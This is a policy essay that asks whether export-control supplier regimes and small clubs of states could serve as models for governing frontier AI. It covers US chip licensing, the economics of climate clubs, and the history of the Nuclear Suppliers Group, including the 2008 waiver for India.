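# Supplier Regimes and Small Clubs of States as Models for Governing Frontier AI

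## What supplier regimes and small clubs of states are

A supplier regime is an informal arrangement in which states that make a sensitive good agree on common rules for exporting it. The four regimes operating today cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and arms together with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A minilateral club is a small group of states that have significant influence over a problem and cooperate on it outside organizations open to all states.

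Supplier regimes and small clubs of states could both serve as models for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few states host most of the chips, data centres and laboratories behind those models. A universal venue is a body that every state may join on equal terms, such as the UN General Assembly, and it has to win over nearly 200 governments. The question is whether those few states could govern the risks among themselves, as nuclear suppliers have tried to do, without waiting for the rest.

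### How a government refuses an export

Supplier regimes work through national export licensing. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing procedure for dual-use goods.

A supplier regime begins with a control list, an agreed list of goods, software and technology that need a licence before export. To decide whether to list an item, governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether anyone can control it, and whether control would be effective. They also apply a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence for unlisted goods that a buyer may want for a nuclear explosive.

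A company that wants to export a listed item then applies for a licence. According to the National Law Review, the application gives the item's classification, technical details and value, the names and owners of the buyer and end user, and a specific statement of what the item is for. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives officials nine days to approve the application, announce that they intend to refuse it, send it back, or pass it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have thirty days to recommend approval or refusal, and any that don't respond are treated as having no objection. Officials may also check that the buyer exists and is what it claims to be, and they take it into account if a foreign government blocks the check.

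Disagreements between departments move up through three committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a ninety-day limit, but time spent on certain steps doesn't count, including consultation with another government when a supplier regime requires it. The domestic process thus makes room for an international commitment. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons, and the applicant has twenty days to respond and can later appeal. If BIS approves, it can attach conditions and send someone after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be.

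All this depends on rather few people. *Export Controls* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the BIS division that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, although controls on Russia and China had grown a good deal in between. Officials elsewhere in government told GAO that BIS had sometimes dropped agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

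Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres, is an example of hardware that needs a licence for export to China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, and must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before the chips are exported.

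Other conditions in the same rule concern supply to American customers rather than how the buyer will use the chips. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. BIS said its aim was to keep American technological superiority. The same licensing system can therefore serve safety or national advantage, and states that coordinate their licensing have to agree on which goal they are pursuing.

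### Treaties, supplier regimes and clubs

If one country refuses a sale and another makes it, the refusal mostly moves the business elsewhere. States that want to avoid this can write a treaty, which is binding under international law on those that ratify it. Treaties are usually open to all states, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is.

A supplier regime has no such legal force. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, which it does not call "members" because no treaty created it. The group does not approve or refuse exports. Each government decides on licences under its own law, so its political commitment to the group's guidelines takes effect only when its domestic rules are changed to match. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China amended two sets of export regulations to match the guidelines after joining in 2004. It added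 a catch-all control on unlisted items and made "full-scope safeguards", international inspection of all the nuclear material in a buyer's country, a condition of supply.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that does not include China, has rules typical of supplier regimes. Under its consensus rule, the regime acts or admits new members only if no member objects. Its no-undercut rule requires a member to consult before selling what another member has refused to sell, but the sale may still go ahead afterwards. A state outside the regime can practise unilateral adherence, which means pledging to follow the rules without getting a vote or access to the members' information. Nobody verifies compliance, and members with doubts about one another's conduct discuss them bilaterally.

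A club in the economist's sense also gives states a reason to join, because it produces a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. It may penalize states that stay out, as climate-club proposals do with a tariff. The existing supplier regimes fit this description badly. Partners in the missile regime have stated that membership entitles nobody to another partner's technology, and nuclear suppliers demand the same assurances from buyers inside their group as from buyers outside it. Members do get a say in the rules and information about who has tried to buy what. A club for frontier AI could offer much more, such as chips or access to models, and calling it a supplier regime would obscure those benefits, which are its most important feature.

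### Minilateralism

According to Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, the scholar Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992. He contrasted it with the American design of the years after 1945. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes that design as opposing discriminatory arrangements, in the belief that they gave the powerful more leverage over the weak, and as keeping the requirements for joining low enough that poor states could hope to meet them.

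In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím argued that large negotiations had stopped working, because the last successful global trade deal dated from 1994 and later attempts had collapsed. Governments should therefore bring together "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem. Naím called this the magic number and estimated it for several problems. Twenty polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, and the Group of Twenty made up 85 percent of the world economy. The number was 21 for nuclear proliferation and 19 for AIDS, where those 19 countries had nearly two thirds of the deaths.

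These estimates do not all measure the same thing. The climate figure counts the states that cause the harm, while the AIDS figure counts the states that suffer it, which may have little power to end it. The nuclear figure includes some countries because they "care about" the problem. For frontier AI, it is natural to count the states that control something developers need, which is already the logic of a supplier regime. That gives a short list, but it measures only whether a state can refuse to supply what it controls, and a state may well be able to refuse without wanting to.

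Naím expected excluded countries to call the approach undemocratic. He replied that a small group can break the deadlock first and then admit anyone willing to accept its rules. Patrick gives the Proliferation Security Initiative as an example of such an arrangement. The United States and a few like-minded states launched it in 2003 to intercept weapons shipments, and others could join if they endorsed the founders' norms. This was an advantage for the founders because the original purpose was more likely to survive as membership grew. Newcomers may view it less favorably, since they had no part in writing the terms.

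On balance, Patrick welcomed the spread of small groups for their speed and flexibility. But he found little concrete evidence that they achieve more than formal organisations, and he warned that they could replace public goods, which benefit everyone, with club goods that benefit only members.

### The production chain of frontier AI

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on which goods and services suppliers could refuse to provide. The table follows the supply chain in the order that goods and services change hands. Compute here means the computing power that developers use to train and run models, counted in operations or chips.

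| Link | What happens there | How a supplier could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Specialist firms build the equipment that forms circuits on silicon | Decline to sell machines, parts or repairs |
| Chip fabrication | A factory, or foundry, makes chips to a customer's design | Turn the customer away |
| Chip design | A design company sells the finished chips under its own name | Decline to sell to a buyer or a country |
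| Data centres | An operator runs many chips together and rents out the compute | Decline to rent to a user |
| Laboratories | A developer trains a model on that compute | Withhold methods and expertise |
| Model weights | Training yields a file of numbers that makes up the model | Keep the file secret, or transfer it only to approved parties |
| Access through an interface | Users send requests to a model on the developer's machines | Close the account or block certain uses |

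The upper links look most like the goods that supplier regimes already handle. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, summarising a report by nineteen experts, listed four properties that make large-scale compute governable: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can exclude people from it, regulators can measure it, and very few companies make it. The report compared AI chips to uranium, which is also slow and expensive to produce. It applied this argument only to high-end data-centre chips and recommended leaving ordinary computers alone.

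The United States has written licence rules for several of these links. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers machines. It is also an example of extraterritorial control, meaning an export rule that applies to goods made abroad because they contain or depend on the controlling state's goods or technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers fabrication and sets out how companies should check the orders they take. The licence requirement for chips depends on ownership as well as location. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, a law firm's note on guidance from May 2026, explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates.

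A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in a data centre abroad. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close that route, effective 19 November. According to the summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

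Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. None of the five is under an arms embargo. The literature review *International AI Institutions* classes such chip controls as a unilateral approach, which relies on the reach of one country's law without a common institution.

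Further down the supply chain, controls also apply to model weights, which are not physical objects. In January 2025 BIS announced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government later rolled back the wider package, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are hard to control in any case, because a thief can copy them and because the developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot refuse anyone access.

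How much suppliers know about the use of their products also depends on their place in the chain. A firm that sells lithography machines cannot tell what the resulting chips will be used to train years later. A laboratory that offers its model through an interface can see users' requests and cut off a user within minutes, but only while it keeps control of the weights.

### A club with China and a club against it

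Any group of states trying to control these links would first have to decide whether to include China, which buys advanced chips and develops frontier models. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three regimes.

A club with China would treat Beijing and Washington as fellow suppliers. Its rules could keep dangerous models from buyers that neither government wants to have them, and perhaps also limit what each government lets its own laboratories do. Under a consensus rule, each would have a veto, and each would have to reveal some of what it knows to its main rival. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for membership on these terms.

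In a club against China, the United States and other countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would deny both to Chinese companies. Much of this policy already exists in American regulations, but it lacks the agreement of other governments, for which extraterritorial controls are a partial substitute. Targeting China would also depart from how supplier regimes present themselves. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods, declare that it "is not directed against any state or group of states". Denying chips to China may slow Chinese laboratories, but it would not regulate laboratories in the member countries.

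Lim (2025), in a presentation published by the Brookings Institution, urged the major powers to recognise their common interest in collective problems rather than build competing blocs, which raise the risk of war. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected universal bodies for some tasks and narrow coalitions for others. They thought Britain was prudent to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit, because wider participation on some issues can temper rivalry. A government could also use both forms at once, refusing to sell China chips while agreeing with it on what neither will sell to anyone else, though each new refusal may give Beijing less reason to keep the agreement.

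## What economic models of clubs predict

The theory of small clubs comes largely from climate economics. For about thirty years, economists have studied why governments that agree on a danger still do so little about it, and whether a group of willing governments could change that.

### Free-riding and the size of agreements

A stable climate is a public good. Countries that do nothing to protect it still benefit, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A government that cuts emissions bears the whole cost of its cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so governments are tempted to free-ride, or enjoy other countries' cuts without making their own.

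William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) quantifies this temptation. In its simplest model, climate damage falls on countries in proportion to their output, so a self-interested country sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from one ton of emissions. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output charges $2.50. The global average price is the efficient price times the sum of the countries' squared output shares. That sum is 10 percent for ten equal countries and about 12 percent for the real distribution of GDP.

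Countries can do better by agreeing to take into account the harm their pollution does to one another, but such agreements stay small. A model from Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, shows why. In an example with ten identical states, each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state ½q². Acting alone, each state cuts 1 unit and gets a net benefit of 9.5. In a club of k members, each member cuts k units because it counts the benefit to all members. If all ten join, each cuts 10 units and gets a net benefit of 50. If one state then quit, the other nine would each cut 9 units and it would cut 1, giving it a net benefit of 81.5.

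The gain from joining as the kth member is −½(k − 1)(k − 3). This is positive for the second member, zero for the third and negative for every later one, regardless of how many states there are. A stable club therefore has two or three members.

The economist Scott Barrett had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Treaties between states have to be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce them, and Barrett found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* restates this result as a choice between agreements with many signatories who promise very little and agreements with a few who promise a lot.

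Barrett qualified this in two ways that matter for other subjects. According to *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), the number of states that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and three is too many for some problems while even 200 is small for others. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) showed that countries will often do better with a treaty that takes effect only if everyone joins than with one that asks more of fewer countries.

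### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's solution was to make staying outside the club expensive, so that countries would join. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, which each can reach with a tax or tradable permits. They charge a flat percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content of the goods, but not on imports from one another.

Tariffs suit this purpose because a large importer gains from imposing them at low rates. They reduce demand for foreign goods, so foreign sellers lower their prices and the exporting country loses. Most sanctions, by contrast, hurt both the country that imposes them and their target. Nordhaus gives the example of Europe, which would raise its own energy prices by punishing Russian energy companies.

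To find out who would join, Nordhaus built a model of 15 regions with data for 2011. Nine are the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, and the other six are groups of countries, such as Latin America. Each region decides based only on its own income, minus climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and losses from tariffs. A club is stable if no region or group of regions could change its membership in a way that leaves every region that switched better off. There are 32,768 possible clubs. Nordhaus's program starts from one of them, picks some regions at random, reverses their membership, and keeps the change if every region it moved is better off. It repeats this until no further change succeeds or the same clubs start to recur.

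Nordhaus ran the program for four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, and 38 of the 44 combinations produced a stable outcome. These are some of them:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, about 4 on average |

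The first row matches the theory of free-riding. Nordhaus also started the program from the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and that club collapsed in every run. The protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had no penalty for staying out.

The failure at $100 shows that a penalty which easily enforces a modest rule may do almost nothing to enforce a demanding one. A large country has to raise its charge from the $2.50 it would set on its own to $25 in the first case, and from $10 to $100 in the second. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before.

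### One country's decision, with and without retaliation

Nordhaus works through the case of the United States, assuming the other rich countries have already joined the club, with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 percent. Without the tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion a year on emissions cuts if it joined and avoid $10.7 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If it stayed out, it would spend $0.3 billion and avoid $7.3 billion in damage, a net gain of $7.0 billion, so it does better outside. With the tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out, and by joining it would gain $36.7 billion from taxing the remaining outsiders. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

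The incentive to join is weaker if outsiders retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that they would not, because a change in trade law would forbid it. If counter-tariffs cancelled the $36.7 billion gain, the United States would still do better by joining, but only by $7.4 billion. It would stay out if counter-tariffs cost it more than a further $7.4 billion. It could also stay out and tax the members' goods itself, which would recover part of its $15.6 billion loss. Most of the incentive in this example therefore depends on other countries accepting the tariffs without retaliating.

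Hagen and Schneider added retaliation to their model of identical states. In the ten-state example, suppose that each tariff brings 1 to the state that imposes it and costs its target 5. The gain from joining then depends on how many are already in:

| Joining as | No tariffs | Only members impose tariffs | Outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th member | −1.5 | 19.5 | −13.5 |
| 6th member | −7.5 | 21.5 | −3.5 |
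| 8th member | −17.5 | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| 10th member | −31.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

A fourth member escapes the tariffs of the three existing members but faces tariffs from the six states still outside. A tenth member escapes the tariffs of nine states and faces no new ones. Hagen and Schneider proved that the turning point is a club of (N + 1)/2 members, where N is the total number of states, or just over half of them. Below that size, a tariff war makes membership less attractive than it would be without tariffs. The example therefore has two stable outcomes, no club and a club of all ten states, and it is hard to move between them.

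Hagen and Schneider used a detailed trade model with regions matching Nordhaus's and found that retaliation sharply reduced the prospects for cooperation. They summarise their published study as concluding that sanctions help only if the club is already large when it introduces them, and that the club needs both Europe and the United States. They also cite Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would not credibly threaten the United States, because it has too much power in world markets.

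*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer, using a model that also lets outsiders retaliate. The model covers 19 economies and 18 industries, and members use the tariffs and export subsidies that best serve their own interests, typically equivalent to a border tax of around 17 percent. The paper finds the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the EU as the only founder, that price is $36 a ton, which cuts world emissions by 13.4 percent. With the United States as a second founder, the price is $53 and the cut is 18.6 percent. Adding China raises the price to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, about two thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve.

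The study also traced the order in which countries join a club founded by the EU and the United States. Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey, which trade heavily with the founders, join first. Each new member raises the penalty for countries still outside, and China joins only in the fifth round, just before India and Australia.

These results conflict less with Hagen and Schneider's than they appear to. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that founders follow the rules. They checked that founders end up better off than they are today, but not whether a founder would gain by quitting, which is what breaks up small clubs in Hagen and Schneider's model. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's figures are best read as what a determined core could achieve. The calculation doesn't cover whether China would be willing to found such a club.

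Payments to reluctant countries might achieve more than penalties alone. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes a design that pays countries whose gains from trade would not cover the cost of carbon pricing. The design supports a carbon price of about $119 a ton and cuts emissions by about half. Nordhaus had ruled out such payments because they invite endless bargaining. If three countries split a surplus of 300 equally, for example, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any other division can be challenged in the same way.

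### The clubs that governments have built

No government has tried Nordhaus's design. The G7 countries founded a body called the Climate Club in December 2022, but it works mainly on cleaner heavy industry and has neither a common carbon price nor a tariff on non-members. It is also open to countries outside the G7, so in Barrett's terms it is broad and shallow.

The EU's carbon border charge has a different kind of penalty. *AI4GCC* (2023) describes it as a tariff on carbon-intensive imports that depends on the gap between the EU's carbon price and the exporting country's. It was to take effect in 2026. An exporting country can lower the charge by taxing carbon itself, but the charge applies only to certain traded goods, so a country that exports few of them has little reason to change its policy. Nordhaus notes that the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a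 border charge would barely affect American coal power, one of the country's largest sources of emissions.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimated the largest emissions cut that carbon border taxes could achieve. If every country added them to the domestic carbon tax that suited it, world emissions would fall by a further 1.3 percent, which is 3.4 percent of the further cut that full cooperation would bring. The effect is small partly because the border taxes in their model depend on the average emissions of a whole industry, so no single firm gains by reducing its own. The EU's scheme uses figures for individual firms where it can, so it may give them somewhat more reason to cut emissions.

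Trade law is another obstacle to a real club. Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit his flat tariff into existing trade rules, and wanted governments to amend them, partly to prohibit retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club that works within those rules. It would accept goods from any country that reaches the same climate goal by its own methods, as a World Trade Organization ruling on shrimp imports required. The paper acknowledges that the legal questions are unsettled, but predicts that a WTO panel would side with the proposal.

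### Applying the models to AI

Climate change is a total-effort problem, in which the harm depends on the sum of what everyone does, so a club that covers 90 percent of emissions can do roughly 90 percent of the job. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the least careful participant, as when several landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. If one reckless developer could cause an AI disaster that reached every country, a club without that developer might achieve very little.

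AI probably lies somewhere between the two. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, which makes the combined risk about 9.6 percent. If nine of them join a club and reduce their own risk to 0.1 percent each, the combined risk falls to about 1.9 percent, so the club removes most of the danger even without the tenth developer. But if the tenth developer's risk is 10 percent, the same reductions by the other nine only lower the combined risk from about 18 percent to 11 percent.

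So it matters a great deal who stays out, and the results from climate models are discouraging. In Nordhaus's simulations, Canada joined in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff and South Africa in 45 percent, mainly because South Africa's carbon-intensive economy would make compliance more expensive. In AI, the state that finds safety rules most burdensome may be the one in the greatest hurry to develop the technology, and its absence would do the most damage.

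Free-riding is less tempting in a weakest-link problem, because a government that lets its own laboratories take risks cannot rely on others to keep it safe, even if they are all careful. It may still race ahead if it doubts that the others are careful or that the danger is real. Nordhaus touched on a related difficulty, a climate threshold beyond which damage becomes unlimited. Many different combinations of cuts would keep the world below the threshold, and an agreement might survive one country's departure but not several countries coming and going. He did not model this case, so the stability of his clubs is weak evidence about agreements to prevent a catastrophe.

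The small number of states with frontier laboratories makes bargaining easier, but it does not increase the share of the harm that those states would suffer. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's 2014 data, the United States produced about 20 percent of world output and China about 18 percent. If the harm from AI were spread in the same proportion, each government acting alone would ignore the roughly four fifths that fell on other countries. That might not matter for a catastrophic risk, where the damage to a government's own country is reason enough to be careful.

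The penalty would also differ from Nordhaus's tariff. A club for AI would most naturally deny outsiders chips or access to models, which brings in no revenue and loses chip companies customers. The punishment therefore also hurts members and gives them a reason to cheat, the weakness that the tariff was meant to avoid. Outsiders can also retaliate, as China can by restricting mineral exports.

Denying a country chips may make it less dependent on the club each year, an effect that a general tariff mostly lacks. The country can build its own chip industry, and the denial protects that industry's home market from foreign competition, whereas a country that faces tariffs cannot create new foreign customers for itself. Access to models is easier to grant and withdraw than chips, but it is worth little as a reward if a comparable open-weight model is free to download.

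Nordhaus's result for a $100 carbon price suggests a limit on what such a club could ask of its members. Chips and model access might be enough to persuade states to accept safety tests or accident reporting. A state barred from training its strongest models would give up far more, perhaps more than any supply of chips could make up for.

In all these models, the threat of a penalty works because an outsider can end the penalty by accepting the club's rules. The American chip controls on China, by contrast, set no safety standard that China could meet to have them lifted, so although they may slow Chinese laboratories, they give Beijing no reason to make those laboratories more careful.

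## What the rules and history of four supplier regimes show

The economic models leave out practical questions about sharing control over a good, such as who writes the control list and who can block a change to it. Governments have worked on these questions in supplier regimes since the 1970s, and before that in a Cold War body stricter than any of them.

### COCOM and what replaced it

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) at the start of the Cold War to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it.

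None of today's regimes gives members a veto over one another's sales. COCOM's members accepted one because they were allies, relied on American protection and agreed on whom they were guarding against. Companies still cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold machines for milling submarine propellers to the Soviet Union, having described the machines as simpler models in its licence papers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers.

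COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995. Russia, once COCOM's main target, became a founding member. A club against China could perhaps revive COCOM's veto if its members were close enough allies, but a club that included China would have to work more like the present regimes.

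| Regime | Goods | Began | Members in 2025–26 | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | 1975 | 48 | In | In | Out |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 1985 | 42 and the EU | Out | Out | In |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 1987 | 35 | In | Out | In |
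| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms and dual-use goods | 1996 | 42 | In | Out | In |

### Seven nuclear suppliers in London

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) explains that Canada had agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, and that the sale came with no inspections. The United States had supplied heavy water for India's nuclear work, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

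The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already required its parties to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections to check that the material stays in peaceful use. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states met between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to work out which exports this rule covered. The list they drew up left out technology such as designs and know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if France undercut them.

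The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows from American records that Kissinger's advisers then offered him a choice between a large public conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the quiet meeting. He wanted other countries to share the work, so that the United States would not "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". The United States approached Moscow and Paris first.

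Moscow was the easier of the two. The Soviet Union exported little nuclear technology at that point, but it could have become a rival seller, and its export policy was already cautious. In War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, William Potter and Sarah Bidgood quote an American official who saw no area of nuclear exports where Soviet policy was less restrictive than American policy. American officials worried that the Soviets would dislike being the only communist state in a group of American allies. Their answer was that Soviet allies could join later, and three did.

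In the London meetings, the Soviet delegation regularly sided with the stricter exporters, according to NTI. The Soviet and US governments held separate talks on proliferation every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, including during some of the worst years of the Cold War (Potter 2009). They also shared intelligence. In August 1977, Moscow told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site, and Western pressure stopped the preparations.

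The London talks are the most encouraging precedent for an agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI, but agreement was unusually easy to reach. Both superpowers already had large arsenals, and neither expected to gain if more countries got nuclear weapons. The guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons, which Stewart attributes to the weapon states' wish to protect their own position. The talks therefore show that rivals can agree to keep a capability from third parties, but they are weak evidence about whether rivals would limit themselves.

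France was harder to win over. Its diplomats did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or to be outvoted in one. West Germany would take part only if all the key suppliers did, and Washington thought Japan unlikely to join without France. When French officials predicted that the talks would produce only the "least common denominator", the American negotiator George Vest replied that this was in the nature of such things. France asked that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. Kissinger agreed to all three requests in April 1975, a few days before the first meeting. The group still decides by consensus, a rule that began as a concession to France.

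The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, addressed to Kissinger, lists what the seven governments broadly agreed to ask of buyers: no nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards on the exported goods, physical protection, and the same conditions on any resale. They disagreed about plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. The United States wanted suppliers to sell such plants only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. France refused, and the other governments, whatever they preferred, would not accept terms stricter than France's.

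Their position makes commercial sense, since a supplier that asks for more than its competitors may lose the order. But it let one government set the standard for all seven. Stewart found that by September, British officials believed four of the seven wanted full-scope safeguards and two more would accept them if France did.

The seven finished their guidelines in November 1975 but did not require full-scope safeguards. They promised only "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Vest told Kissinger that the text closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology at home.

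Choosing new members was also awkward. The founders brought in eight more European states but left out Australia, because inviting it for its uranium would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. They also discussed admitting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision. After leaks to the press, fifteen governments published the guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978, partly to answer the charge that they were running a secret cartel.

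That charge has never fully gone away. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) replies that its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. It gives no figures and its meetings remain confidential, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

### Fourteen years without a meeting

The group met in September 1977 and then not again until 1991. President Carter's administration cared most about reprocessing and moved that subject into a separate international study. France said in June 1977 that it would oppose further meetings, partly because developing countries would resent them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. A summary of British–Soviet talks in April 1978 shows that the Soviet Union was still pressing for agreement on full safeguards (Nonproarchive, *Pages 21-25 from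 FCO 66/1098*, 2023).

The guidelines stayed in force during this time, but nobody updated them. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to motors. Lifts and many other ordinary machines use inverters, but certain high-frequency models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inverters were not on the list because the group had never seriously discussed dual-use goods.

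Britain decided in 1978 to control inverters itself. It then approached five known manufacturing countries and six possible ones, one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year. Stewart blames the delay on the lack of a working forum, and he is probably partly right. But his archival evidence also shows that Britain had reasons to avoid the group even if it had been meeting. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the affair to draw Pakistan closer, and France preferred informal contacts. When a group includes a rival, members may not share their most urgent intelligence there.

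Iraq's weapons programme revived the group. Iraq belonged to the NPT, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had a secret weapons programme and had bought unlisted dual-use goods to make listed ones itself. The suppliers met in The Hague in March 1991, and a working group drafted a dual-use list in four meetings over about nine months. Its chairman, Carlton Thorne, later insisted that officials had understood the problem well before the war and that the war mainly gave them the political support to act.

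In Warsaw in April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the dual-use list and a no-undercut rule for it. The members also made full-scope safeguards a condition for new exports of listed nuclear goods to states without nuclear weapons. France had dropped its objection by then and joined the NPT that August. With every member in the treaty, the condition no longer hindered trade among them.

The main American aim of 1974 thus took eighteen years to achieve and required a war and a change of French policy. Routine updates are faster but still slow by the standards of AI. A full review of the group's lists ran from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments. The group has no permanent secretariat or general budget. Japan distributes the documents, the United States runs the information system and Germany hosts the website.

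### The waiver for India

The 1992 condition shut India out of most nuclear trade. India had never signed the NPT and would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. In 2005 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, agreed to work towards civil nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 it asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India.

The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the meeting in Vienna in September 2008. Six of the 45 members led the resistance to an exemption for India: Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. They wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon, and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded an exemption without such conditions. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned governments throughout the talks. Austria, Ireland and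 New Zealand held out longest, then gave way after small changes to the text and a statement from India's foreign minister that repeated existing policy. According to Lewis (2008), China also resisted behind the scenes until President Bush spoke to President Hu.

Any one of these governments could have stopped the waiver under the consensus rule, but none was willing to be the last to say no to the United States. The rule formally gives Ireland the same power as the United States, but a small state faces much worse consequences for using it.

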